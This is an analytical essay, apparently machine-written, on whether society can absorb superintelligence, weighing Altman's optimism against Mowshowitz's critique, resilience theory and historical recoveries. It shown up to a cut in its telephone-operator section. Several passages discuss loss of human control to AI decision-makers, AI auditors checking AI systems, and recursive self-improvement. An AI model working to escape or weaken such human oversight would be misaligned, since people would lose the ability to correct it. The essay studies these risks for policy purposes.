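# Can society absorb superintelligence, and what is "society" when AI systems hold the most capable roles?

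## The claim that society will adapt to superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and much of the debate is about whether such systems would do what their makers want. If they do, a separate question is whether they can be absorbed by the courts, labour markets, schools and governments that people built for human workers and officials, and whether those institutions would still belong to people afterwards.

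In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a hopeful answer in *The Gentle Singularity*. He proposed two steps. The first is to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, users or humanity intend. Altman focuses on humanity, and wants a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. This step relies on his claim that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". Altman expects plenty of mistakes and some things to "go really wrong", but he thinks people will learn fast enough to get most of the benefit and little of the harm.

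Altman qualifies this claim. He says society will adapt "if we can harness the collective will and wisdom of people", and he wants users to have freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". So he does not rely on resilience alone. He assumes that by the time it is needed, people have solved alignment and kept power spread out, and society has agreed on some limits. He does not explain how any of this would happen, except to say that the sooner the conversation starts, the better.

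His argument is mostly historical. He writes that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything" and cites job change after the industrial revolution as a recent example. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get richer so quickly that it could consider policies nobody can seriously entertain now. He adds that people quickly get used to new technology, so those who were amazed that a machine could write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He also thinks humans have one lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people and not very much about machines.

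In an earlier essay, *Three Observations*, Altman described roughly how society could adapt. He wrote that OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly to give society and the technology "time to co-evolve". A company releases a modest system, people learn what it disrupts and change their habits and rules, and then the company releases a stronger one. This works as long as each step is small and people have enough time to respond before the next one.

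### Terms, and how near the question is

OpenAI has used "superintelligence" in different senses. *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023) used it for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Sam Altman loosely describes as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. By April 2026, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), OpenAI used the term for the point at which AI systems can outperform the smartest humans. Society would find it easier to adapt to machines slightly better than the top scientists than to machines whose work those scientists cannot follow, so evidence that it can adapt to the first kind is little evidence that it can adapt to the second.

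An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other systems. In *Three Observations*, Altman asked readers to imagine a software agent that needs a lot of supervision but is roughly as good as an engineer with a few years' experience on tasks of up to a couple of days. He then asked them to imagine a million of these agents, and the same in every field of knowledge work. In November 2026 he claimed that 10,000 agents, working for about four days with "no hierarchy", had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. The National reported the claim in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify it.

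Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to those who use it, and so far it is very uneven. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) tracks AI spending by American businesses that use Ramp's financial services. It reports that 1% of these firms provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. In October 2026, the median firm in that top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of the economy, but a gap of several hundredfold is hard to attribute to sampling. Altman's second step requires superintelligence to be widely held, but a product can be on sale to everyone for years while most firms barely use it.

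An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, market, school or parliament. In Altman's plan, institutions would have to set the "broad bounds".

How soon this becomes urgent depends on how fast AI advances, and the evidence on that is mixed. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though human researchers still control the process. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) gives the company's own figure for its AI model, Claude, which also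 suggests that AI is contributing to the speed-up.

But METR's researchers also find that AI is much better at work a computer can check than at work that calls for judgement. In its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on usage data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than the well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, society has more time to adapt than the benchmarks suggest. But AI's unevenness also complicates adaptation, because deciding what rules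 a new technology needs is mostly a matter of judgement. AI may therefore begin to disrupt institutions some time before it can help much in repairing them.

### The argument in five premises

Altman never set out his case as a formal argument. The following reconstruction is based on his two essays and includes his unstated assumptions.

1. Societies adapted to earlier transformative technologies.
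2. Superintelligence sets them the same kind of task.
3. Adaptation will be fast enough.
4. Mistakes along the way will be recoverable.
5. The society that adapts consists of people, and people direct it.

Therefore wide access to superintelligence will bring large benefits and limited harm.

Society's record of coping with electricity is evidence about superintelligence only if the new task resembles the old one. The argument also depends on the premises about speed and recovery, because learning from mistakes takes time and requires that someone still be in a position to learn. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman does not quite state that people will direct the process, but he implies it by writing that "we" will learn and adapt and that the systems will do what "we" want.

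Two accounts from OpenAI's own circle attribute society's past adaptation to new technologies to deliberate action. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved in March 2026 to lead work on resilience at the company's nonprofit foundation (Sources, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he recalls that after Edison's first power station lit Manhattan in 1882, electricity brought fires, electrocutions and public panic. Insulated wire, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code made it safe. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe," he concludes. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, likewise credits earlier recoveries to "proactive political choices". The historical premise still holds, but it is less reassuring, because societies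 adapted when particular people built particular institutions, often after the damage, and nothing in that record guarantees that someone will do so next time.

Altman himself has given mixed answers on whether AGI resembles earlier technologies. In *Three Observations*, he called it "just another tool" in the scaffolding of human progress, then wrote in the next sentence that it is also the beginning of something, and that it is hard not to say "this time it's different". He meant the second remark as good news about growth and medicine. But a change large enough to cure all diseases may also be large enough to undermine the inference that society will adapt because it adapted to the industrial revolution.

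Of the claim's premises, the one about speed is the most weakened by what its own supporters write. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman envisages AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. He also says that technological progress will keep accelerating and that people will keep adapting, but he gives no reason why parliaments or schools should speed up along with the laboratories. Zaremba calls speed the "one critical difference" from earlier technologies. He says resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but society has only years to develop it for AI. His answer is that people must build the protections alongside the technology, and more than $130 million in grants for that work was nearly final when he wrote. Such a programme would make little sense if society adapted quickly without it.

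As for recovery, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". A defender of Altman's plan can reply that its first step, aligning the systems, leaves only ordinary mistakes, but this is true only if the systems are aligned with humanity as a whole. A system aligned with its user will help a user who wants to build a pathogen, and cheap, wide access lets more such users use it. Zaremba reports that OpenAI's early team thought AI's benefits depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that he and his colleagues now consider it "only one part of the puzzle".

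### Mowshowitz's two questions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Altman's essay almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for publishing the essay but objected that the plan "passes the buck" to society.

The first question, "Why should we expect society to be resilient in this situation?", mainly challenges the premise that superintelligence will be like earlier technologies. Earlier tools made people more capable, and people then found new things to do with them. Superintelligence, as Altman describes it, would also do the new things. Mowshowitz expects the same sequence as in chess. At first, humans beat the machines. Then the machines beat humans, though for a while a human and a machine together could beat a machine alone. Eventually the human partner stopped adding anything. A worker who loses one job to a machine can retrain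 for another, but retraining doesn't help if AI learns each new job faster and does it better.

The same question also applies to the premise that mistakes will be recoverable. Mowshowitz says that some shocks are like decapitation, which nobody adapts to because it kills, and that others take away the resources people need to survive or compete. His *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* had already criticized the reasoning behind gradual release, arguing that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. Co-evolution by frequent release has this weakness, because people can learn little about the next release from the last harmless one if the next is a much larger step.

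By November 2026, Mowshowitz thought the steps were getting larger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean "We are running out of time." (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI designing its own successors.) METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

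Mowshowitz also questions the premise that people direct the process, asking, "What even is 'society' when the smartest minds, most capable agents, are AIs?" If AI agents do most of the research, trading, drafting and advising, something may well adapt quickly to superintelligence, but it is not obvious that the human public would be what adapts, or that the adaptation would be for people's sake. Mowshowitz applies this point to Altman's expectation that people will gradually renegotiate the social contract as the world gets richer, and doubts that they could still demand or enforce one. He thinks a very rich world would probably treat its less fortunate members well, but that nothing would force those at the top to do so.

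Mowshowitz also finds a conflict in the plan. Altman wants users to have a lot of freedom, and he wants AI systems to act on what humanity collectively wants. When a user asks for something that humanity would rather not have, the system cannot satisfy both. Altman gives the social media feed as an example of misaligned AI, but Mowshowitz points out that such a feed is well aligned with the company that runs it. Whether a system counts as aligned therefore depends on whose wishes it is supposed to serve. A feed that served each user's considered wishes might still keep people from making new friends, and so fail by the collective standard.

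Some of these objections are stronger than others. Mowshowitz assumes that AI will do everything better than people, "except insofar as the thing doesn't count unless a human does it", and that exception may be large. People still play chess, for example, and want human opponents, which is roughly Altman's remark about people caring for people. But the exception may not cover the roles that carry power. Chess players can insist on a human opponent because they play for enjoyment, but a ministry or bank that insists on human analysts makes worse decisions as a result. Mowshowitz also defends Altman better than Altman did. He argues that naming the hard trade-offs now would only invite attack, and that a richer world with superintelligent advisers could settle them later. He grants that this is a reasonable plan if people are then "still alive and in control over the future". The defence therefore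 assumes continued human direction, which his second question puts in doubt.

### Altman's position in November 2026

Altman remains confident that society will adapt. At ADIPEC, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, he said on 2 November 2026 that AI had gone within the year from mostly trailing the smartest scientists to being "mostly smarter than them", and that he believed society would "navigate through this all fine", The National reported. The assessment of AI's abilities is his own, and he sells the technology. His reassurance may also be narrower than it sounds, because he was responding to worries about jobs, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's *UAE world's most forward-looking country for AI adoption* (2026).

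Altman was far less relaxed about who stays in charge. He told the same audience that there should be no gradual "we are going to let AI decide what is best for us", according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. He has also said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. At the end of the month he co-signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *The Gentle Singularity* took human direction of the process for granted. Seventeen months later, Altman was campaigning for it, while still telling audiences that the adjustment to new kinds of work would go well.

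## What resilience means and how it is measured

When Altman calls society resilient, he might mean that it returns to normal after a shock, that it survives in recognisable form, or only that something workable takes its place. A society can be resilient in one of these senses but not another. Ecologists and disaster researchers have spent about fifty years separating these meanings, and most of their distinctions apply to AI.

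### Returning to normal, surviving and changing

The more traditional sense of resilience assumes that a system has one normal state. In this sense, a system is more resilient the harder it is to push out of that state and the faster it returns. For example, a power grid that restores supply within an hour is more resilient than one that takes a day.

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) called that property stability and used "resilience" to mean how much change a system can absorb while the relationships that make it up persist. His main example is the forest of eastern Canada and an insect pest, the spruce budworm. The budworm is rare for decades at a time. Then, after several dry years in a forest full of mature fir, it multiplies and kills the fir over large areas. By this definition, the forest is very unstable. But the outbreaks mostly spare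 the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir grows back. The same mix of species has lasted for centuries, and Holling argues that it has lasted because of these fluctuations.

Efforts to hold a system steady can make it less stable. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) describes grasslands in east and south Africa where wild herds once grazed in short, intense bursts, which kept deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses in the mix. Ranchers then stocked cattle at a constant moderate level. This favoured grasses that grow faster but cannot stand drought, and yields rose. Eventually a drought that the old grassland would have survived turned the land to shrubs, and the grass did not return. By 1996 Holling was calling the two properties engineering resilience and ecological resilience, and he used the ranches to show that the first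 can be high while the second is collapsing.

In 2001, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, showed how to put a number on ecological resilience, using lakes that collect phosphorus from farms. Such a lake can settle into either clear or murky water, and each condition tends to sustain itself. For a given amount of phosphorus in the sediment, let w_c be the level of phosphorus in the water at which a clear lake settles, and w_u the higher level beyond which the lake tips over into the murky condition. The resilience of the clear lake is the distance between them:

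$$R = w_u - w_c$$

The lake recovers from a storm that washes in less phosphorus than R, but a storm that washes in more pushes it past its tipping point. When the sediment holds very little phosphorus, there is no tipping point, and the clear lake recovers from a storm of any size. As phosphorus builds up in the sediment over the years, R shrinks and eventually reaches zero. The water can look fine for most of this time because the phosphorus that reduces R is in the sediment.

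The analogy to AI is loose, but it is a reason to distrust a record without disruptions. If AI systems handle every case in an office for five years without interruption, the office looks excellent by the engineering measure. Meanwhile, the staff who could do the work by hand retire, and nobody learns how long an outage the office could survive until one happens.

Neither of Holling's two senses covers deliberate change well, so disaster researchers often split resilience into capacities. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies this split to AI. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to absorb a shock, respond and recover. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan for later shocks and change rules and practices so that they do less harm. Transformative capacity is the ability to replace a system's structure when people can no longer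 keep the old one. Gandhi and colleagues note that these capacities can conflict, because coping tends to preserve a system's existing structure while the other two may require people to give it up.

*Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) makes a similar distinction and illustrates transformation with southeastern Zimbabwe. After decades of cattle ranching, the land had become poor for livestock and the terms of trade had worsened. A severe drought in the early 1980s triggered the change. Many separate ranches became a few large wildlife conservancies, without cattle or fences, managed collectively for tourism and hunting. The ranching system was gone, so it had not been resilient in Holling's sense, but people in the region had found another way to make a living.

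### Resilience of what, to what and for whom

Carpenter and colleagues argue that to assess resilience, one must first specify the state of the system and the disturbance. They add that the state need not be a good one, since a polluted lake or a dictatorship can be highly resilient.

Their examples also show that whether a society seems resilient can depend on the period or area considered. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies to last, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Over a longer period, the axes made those societies more fragile, because once too much forest had gone, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. Similarly, a region may persist through a drought only because the central government sends supplies, but if enough regions need such support, the state itself may be in trouble.

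Meerow and Newell (2016) put "for whom", the question of who gains and who loses, first in their title, *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?* Fainstein (2014), in *Resilience and Justice*, makes the sharper complaint that talk of resilience hides conflict, because planners present complicated models in which everything affects everything else, and readers lose sight of who made a decision and who benefits.

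Altman doesn't specify any of this in his sentence about society. He could mean total output, household incomes, courts or elections. The shock could be a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week, or the gradual replacement of nearly everyone who works in them. Replacing hospital staff with AI systems that work around the clock might help a country cope very well with the cyberattack, but also make it much less able to do without those systems.

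### From an AI capability to its harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account of what adaptation to AI would involve in practice. It distinguishes between changing which capabilities companies build and who gets them, and adaptation, which it defines as changes in the rest of society that reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

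They think control over capabilities will get harder as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Developers can release models without safeguards, and users can sometimes remove existing ones cheaply. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

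On their account, harm from AI happens in five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has a wider impact. Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write convincing personal emails to a company's staff. The initial harm is that an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, and the impact could include deaths.

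Adaptation works on the later links in the chain, through avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance reduces the harmful use by making it harder or less attractive. The company can keep its staff's contact details off the internet, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter people. Defence is meant to stop the emails that do arrive from working, for instance through staff training and strict limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy is meant to limit the harm once the criminal has got in. For example, the company might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what he has bought.

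To do this for one threat after another, a society has to repeat a cycle in which people identify and assess the risks, develop and compare possible responses, put some into practice, measure whether they helped, and then return to the risks that remain. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle effectively, though they acknowledge that the word has other meanings. Their definition is close to adaptive capacity, and it has the advantage that one can check whether a society has the necessary parts, such as people collecting reports of AI incidents and an agency with the money and legal power to act on them.

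The last step has failed before. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of smoking, whose harm was widely understood for decades before governments did much to reduce it. They also warn that some damage may be permanent if nobody acts early. Sudden mass unemployment, for example, could cause unrest that makes every later repair harder. Apart from whether the cycle can keep pace with AI, a society can also start it too late.

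### Who carries out the remedy

Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a case they call loss of control to AI decision-makers. This last case doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Company boards, ministries and armies find that AI makes decisions more cheaply or better than people, so they hand over more of them. The work and its records become too difficult for people to follow, so these organizations come to rely on AI auditors as well. The initial harm is that AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. The impact could be a few terrible decisions by systems that decide better than people on average, or it could be a permanent loss of control.

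Avoidance here means that regulators keep AI out of certain roles until someone has shown it is trustworthy, much as they require trials for new medicines. For defence, the law can require a human to approve certain decisions and can protect whistleblowers, and auditors can check decisions before anyone acts on them. Bernardi and colleagues also count as defence work on making AI systems follow people's wishes where people cannot supervise them effectively. For remedy, they suggest that government agencies could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its post, as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. They also suggest that institutions could pool incident reports to spot failures too scattered for any one of them to notice.

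In the email case, the criminal who breaks into the company has no control over the people who repair the damage. But in the AI case, the initial harm is that people can no longer oversee important decisions, and Bernardi and colleagues list government policymakers among the people AI might replace. The agency that should remove a harmful AI executive may depend on AI to notice the problem, make the legal case and run the company afterwards, and an official who signs the removal order without being able to judge it adds very little oversight.

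AI systems might still be able to provide the oversight. A government could use auditing systems from a different developer, whose faults are unlikely to match those of the systems under audit, and officials could plant errors to see whether the auditors catch them. People would then be checking the auditors by sampling, as they already do with many human experts. But the auditors would have to be aligned with the public, so society's ability to adapt would depend on the developer's success at alignment, even though adaptation is supposed to help when control over the technology has failed.

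Without trustworthy AI auditors, the remedy needs people who can recognise a bad decision, have the power to reverse it and can keep the institution going while they replace the system. Avoidance helps preserve such people by keeping humans in some of the posts. A government that skips avoidance because it expects to be able to intervene later may therefore lose that ability. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as aids to brainstorming and do not claim that the measures would work, so this is more a gap than an error, but it is a large gap for anyone who wants to apply their definition of resilience to superintelligence.

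### A society that lives on transfers

Suppose that within five years AI does nearly all office work and output doubles. Most people live on state payments, and they cannot influence how large the payments are or who qualifies. Is this society resilient?

By the engineering measure, the answer depends on whether one tracks output, which never fell, or office employment, which collapsed and never recovered. Applying Holling's 1973 definition requires deciding which relationships are essential to this society. Companies still trade, courts still sit, and the state still taxes and spends, but most people no longer earn a living from work that others need. If that relationship was essential, the society has shifted into a different regime, which may itself be very resilient, as a dictatorship can be.

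The society has very good coping capacity, since most households lost their earnings and still had money coming in. It also seems to have adaptive capacity, because somebody rewrote the tax and benefit rules within five years. But Walker and colleagues define adaptability as the ability of the actors in a system to influence its resilience, and most of the actors here have no such ability. If next year's payments are too small, they can do nothing about it. The evidence for transformative capacity is also mixed. A new system has replaced the old one, but that doesn't show that the society's members had the capacity to bring the change about.

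Bernardi and colleagues' scheme could count the outcome as a success. They note in a footnote that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn, leaving them better off "at least financially". With output doubled, the state could afford that. Compensation would be a complete remedy only if lost influence is not counted as a harm, and the scheme allows but does not require counting it. Their cycle is a little more demanding, because they want the people who assess risks to consider the interests and views of everyone with a stake. Officials in this society could do so out of kindness, but nobody could force them to.

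Many pensioners already live mainly on transfers, and few people think that their countries have failed. Pensioners can help protect that income because they vote, often in large numbers, and governments that cut pensions risk losing those votes. Without that influence, pensioners would be in the same position as Carpenter and colleagues' drought-stricken region, which persists as long as outsiders keep sending supplies.

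Altman could therefore be right that society will prove resilient, and Mowshowitz could be right to fear the result, about the same country. That country would be resilient if measured by output, basic provision or whether some working order exists, but not by any definition that requires most people to help manage what happens to them. Altman himself wants people to set the limits on AI, so by his own standard society must be resilient in one of the more demanding senses.

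### Measuring resilience before the shock

Cutter (2016), in *Resilience to What?*, notes that research and policy communities mean different things by resilience, which affects how they measure it. A further difficulty with AI is that nobody can wait for the shock and see who recovers. Gandhi and colleagues therefore use indicators, as many disaster researchers do. They first decide which underlying capacities matter, then choose observable stand-ins for them.

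Their framework sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers resources for immediate response, such as medical stockpiles and teams that handle cyberattacks. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They include transformative capacity in this group, and their examples of it are mostly new tools, such as AI that detects disease outbreaks. This idea of transformation involves much less change than the Zimbabwean example, in which the ranches themselves disappeared.

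They tried the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. The results are a mixed bag:

| | Better signs | Worse signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 3.2 infant deaths per 1,000 births (OECD average 4.0) | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6); 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff had suffered cyberattacks (OECD average 19.5%) |
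| Coping capacity | Top marks for real-time disease surveillance | Only two of six Queensland hospitals in one survey had held chemical or biological training in the past year |
| Adaptive capacity | Top tier of an international cybersecurity ranking | Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

Australia ranks in the top tier worldwide for cybersecurity, yet most of its government bodies fail the country's own requirements. This may be because a country can score well on an index for having a strategy and an agency, while the domestic figure measures what the bodies do. Some of the proxy measures are also weak. Gandhi and colleagues estimate the supply of cybersecurity professionals by counting software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and most of those developers presumably work on other things.

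The main problem they report is that they had no baseline, because they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected scores for other countries. They could say that Australia might do well to improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of dangerous materials and its government's cybersecurity, but not whether it was ready. Comparing countries would only partly help, since even the highest-scoring country could be unprepared for a shock that none of them has faced.

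The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI, the risk that matters most for superintelligence. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for it but found the definitions too undeveloped to use. The society that lives on transfers would probably score well, because it would do well on several of the suggested indicators of low vulnerability, namely national income per head, few people in extreme poverty and tax revenue as a share of the economy. An indicator for democracy might detect the problem, but only if it measured whether votes change anything rather than whether elections take place. Better indicators would track, for example, how many people could still do a ministry's work without AI, or how long officials take to overrule an AI system and enforce their decision.

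### A preparedness index meets a pandemic

Much of the biological part of the Australian trial relied on the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. Unlike any index of resilience to AI, it can be checked against a real crisis. Its first edition appeared in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. The United States then recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, and the United Kingdom also had a bad first year.

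Early studies cast doubt on the index. In 2020, Haider and colleagues found no correlation between countries' scores and their COVID-19 death rates. Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores suffered a greater burden of disease. Neither result shows that preparation is useless or harmful, because high-scoring countries tend to be rich. Rich countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for the old. They are also better at testing people and recording causes of death, so more of their deaths appeared in the statistics.

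Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both in 2023 by using age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Countries with higher scores had lower mortality on one set of estimates, but not on others that rely more on officially reported deaths, so the result is encouraging but not settled.

The index therefore probably measured something real. But in 2019 it was a poor guide to what was about to happen to Americans, perhaps because a country can have laboratories and plans without using them well, and using them well depends on politicians and public trust. Establishing even this much took more than three years, although deaths are relatively easy to count. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's role in causing harm is often more indirect, diffuse and unpredictable than that of smoking or climate change. So an index of resilience to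 AI could be badly wrong for a long time before anyone could prove it.

### Resilience as the aim of policy

Despite these difficulties, a March 2026 paper from RAND, a nonprofit research institution in the United States, argues that resilience should be the central goal of public policy on AI. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It starts from the disagreement among leading experts about how fast AI will progress, whether fast progress is desirable and how governments should respond. It criticizes doing nothing, which it says was the general approach to social media, and waiting to see, which it says is the present approach to AI. It argues that neither has made society better able to withstand the pressure.

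This argument is good but limited. A government that does not know which future it will get should prefer measures that help in many of them. Backup systems for hospitals and better disease surveillance, for example, would be worth having even if AI progress stalled. According to another RAND paper, resilience becomes more important as risks grow more severe and spread more easily between systems. In mild futures it protects profit margins and competitive positions, while in bad ones it may determine whether an organisation or even a country survives.

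But people who agree on every forecast about AI may still disagree about whether to preserve wage labour, or whether a generous income makes up for having no say in it, and resilience cannot settle those disagreements. Fainstein's complaint applies here, because a ministry can announce a resilience strategy without saying which of these things it has decided to give up. A resilience policy that protected output, incomes and public order would be compatible with the society that lives on transfers. To rule that society out, the policy must also protect the public's ability to change the rules, and policymakers should preferably add that protection while they still need the public's consent.

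## What earlier upheavals show about adaptation

Altman assumes that societies adapted to earlier transformative technologies, and that adapting to superintelligence is the same kind of task. Economists and sociologists have studied several past upheavals closely enough to test the first assumption. Most of their cases show a recovery, but often not for the people who had been harmed.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

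During the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, mostly in the last five months. They destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities, killed 300,000 people and left 40% of residents homeless. In 2002, Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, asked whether the bombed cities ever regained their prewar size relative to other Japanese cities. They used population figures for 303 cities, about 80% of which the bombers had barely damaged.

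Let $s$ be the logarithm of a city's share of Japan's population, $\nu$ the change in $s$ that the bombing caused, and $\rho$ the fraction of that change that is still there in 1960. Then

$$s_{1960} - s_{1947} = (\rho - 1)\,\nu + \text{other influences}$$

If the damage is permanent, $\rho$ is 1, and bombed cities grow no faster after the war than other cities. If the bombed cities recover completely, $\rho$ is 0 and the coefficient on $\nu$ is −1. Cities also grew or shrank during the war for reasons unrelated to bombs, so Davis and Weinstein isolated the part of the change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. They estimated a coefficient of −1.05, which means full recovery within 15 years. When they allowed for each city's growth before the war, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Government rebuilding money explains very little of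 the recovery. The worst-hit cities grew by 55% to 96%, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

A later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004), found that bombed cities typically regained even the particular industries they had before the bombing.

This is probably the best statistical evidence for Altman's first premise, but it measures only each city's share of the population, which can recover even if the whole country stays poor. Japan did not stay poor, but that is a separate fact. Most of the lost residents were refugees who could go home, and in the 144 cities with any casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population. Hiroshima is a harder test because the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of its people, yet the city also returned to its earlier growth trend, a little later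 than other cities.

Davis and Weinstein mainly credit geography, since the harbours, rivers and plains survived the fires. Newer research on Hiroshima suggests that this explanation is incomplete. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, the destroyed centre was the city's main economic hub again within five years, and observable natural and transport advantages do not explain why. Yamagishi (2023) attributes the rebuilding to agglomeration, meaning the benefits that people and firms get from being near each other, and to people's expectation that others would also rebuild in the centre.

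In some places, the harm lasted longer than the population figures indicate. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a study of Tokyo in which Smith and two colleagues used aerial photographs to measure the damage to each neighbourhood. Decades later, the worst-hit neighbourhoods still had slightly worse social and economic outcomes. Smith suggests this may be partly because no government programme compensated the victims. He adds that results from other countries are mixed. West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not, perhaps because central planning held back the rebuilding of homes. In Cambodia, unexploded American bombs left fertile land too dangerous to farm and slowed development long after the war.

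### Cooperation after disasters

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli spent half a century studying how people treat each other in the days after a disaster, when the usual authorities may be missing. In 1963 he and two colleagues founded the Disaster Research Center, which sent researchers to disaster sites, often within days, to interview survivors and officials. Over hundreds of events, they found that people rarely panicked, looting was uncommon after natural disasters in the United States, and neighbours carried out many of the first rescues before professionals arrived.

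Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006), in *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, concluded from fieldwork that helpful behaviour was far more common than violence and looting after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, although news reports had been full of both. Hotels and hospitals improvised. In one working-class neighbourhood, a group of friends who called themselves the "Robin Hood Looters" found boats, rescued people and fed them with food from abandoned buildings.

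This is good evidence that people can cope, and Altman could fairly cite it, but it is weaker evidence about the following years. New Orleans had about 485,000 people in 2000 and 384,000 in 2020, although it was already shrinking before the storm. Cooperation can also break down when there is somebody to blame, and harm from AI will usually involve a company. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Picou and colleagues studied the Alaskan fishing town of Cordova and found that the long lawsuit against Exxon was a major source of stress for residents.

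Quarantelli thought Katrina belonged in a different category from most disasters. In an ordinary disaster, the damage covers part of a community, officials can still work, and nearby towns send help. In what he called a catastrophe, most of the community is damaged, many officials cannot do their jobs, and nearby towns need help themselves. He warned planners not to treat a catastrophe as just a bigger disaster.

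### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Bombs and floods destroy things that people then want back, whereas a new machine may remove the reason for employing someone at all. The automation of American telephone exchanges is the closest thing to a clean experiment on this. Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Over the next two decades, it replaced most operators with mechanical switches in over half of the network, usually converting a whole town at once.

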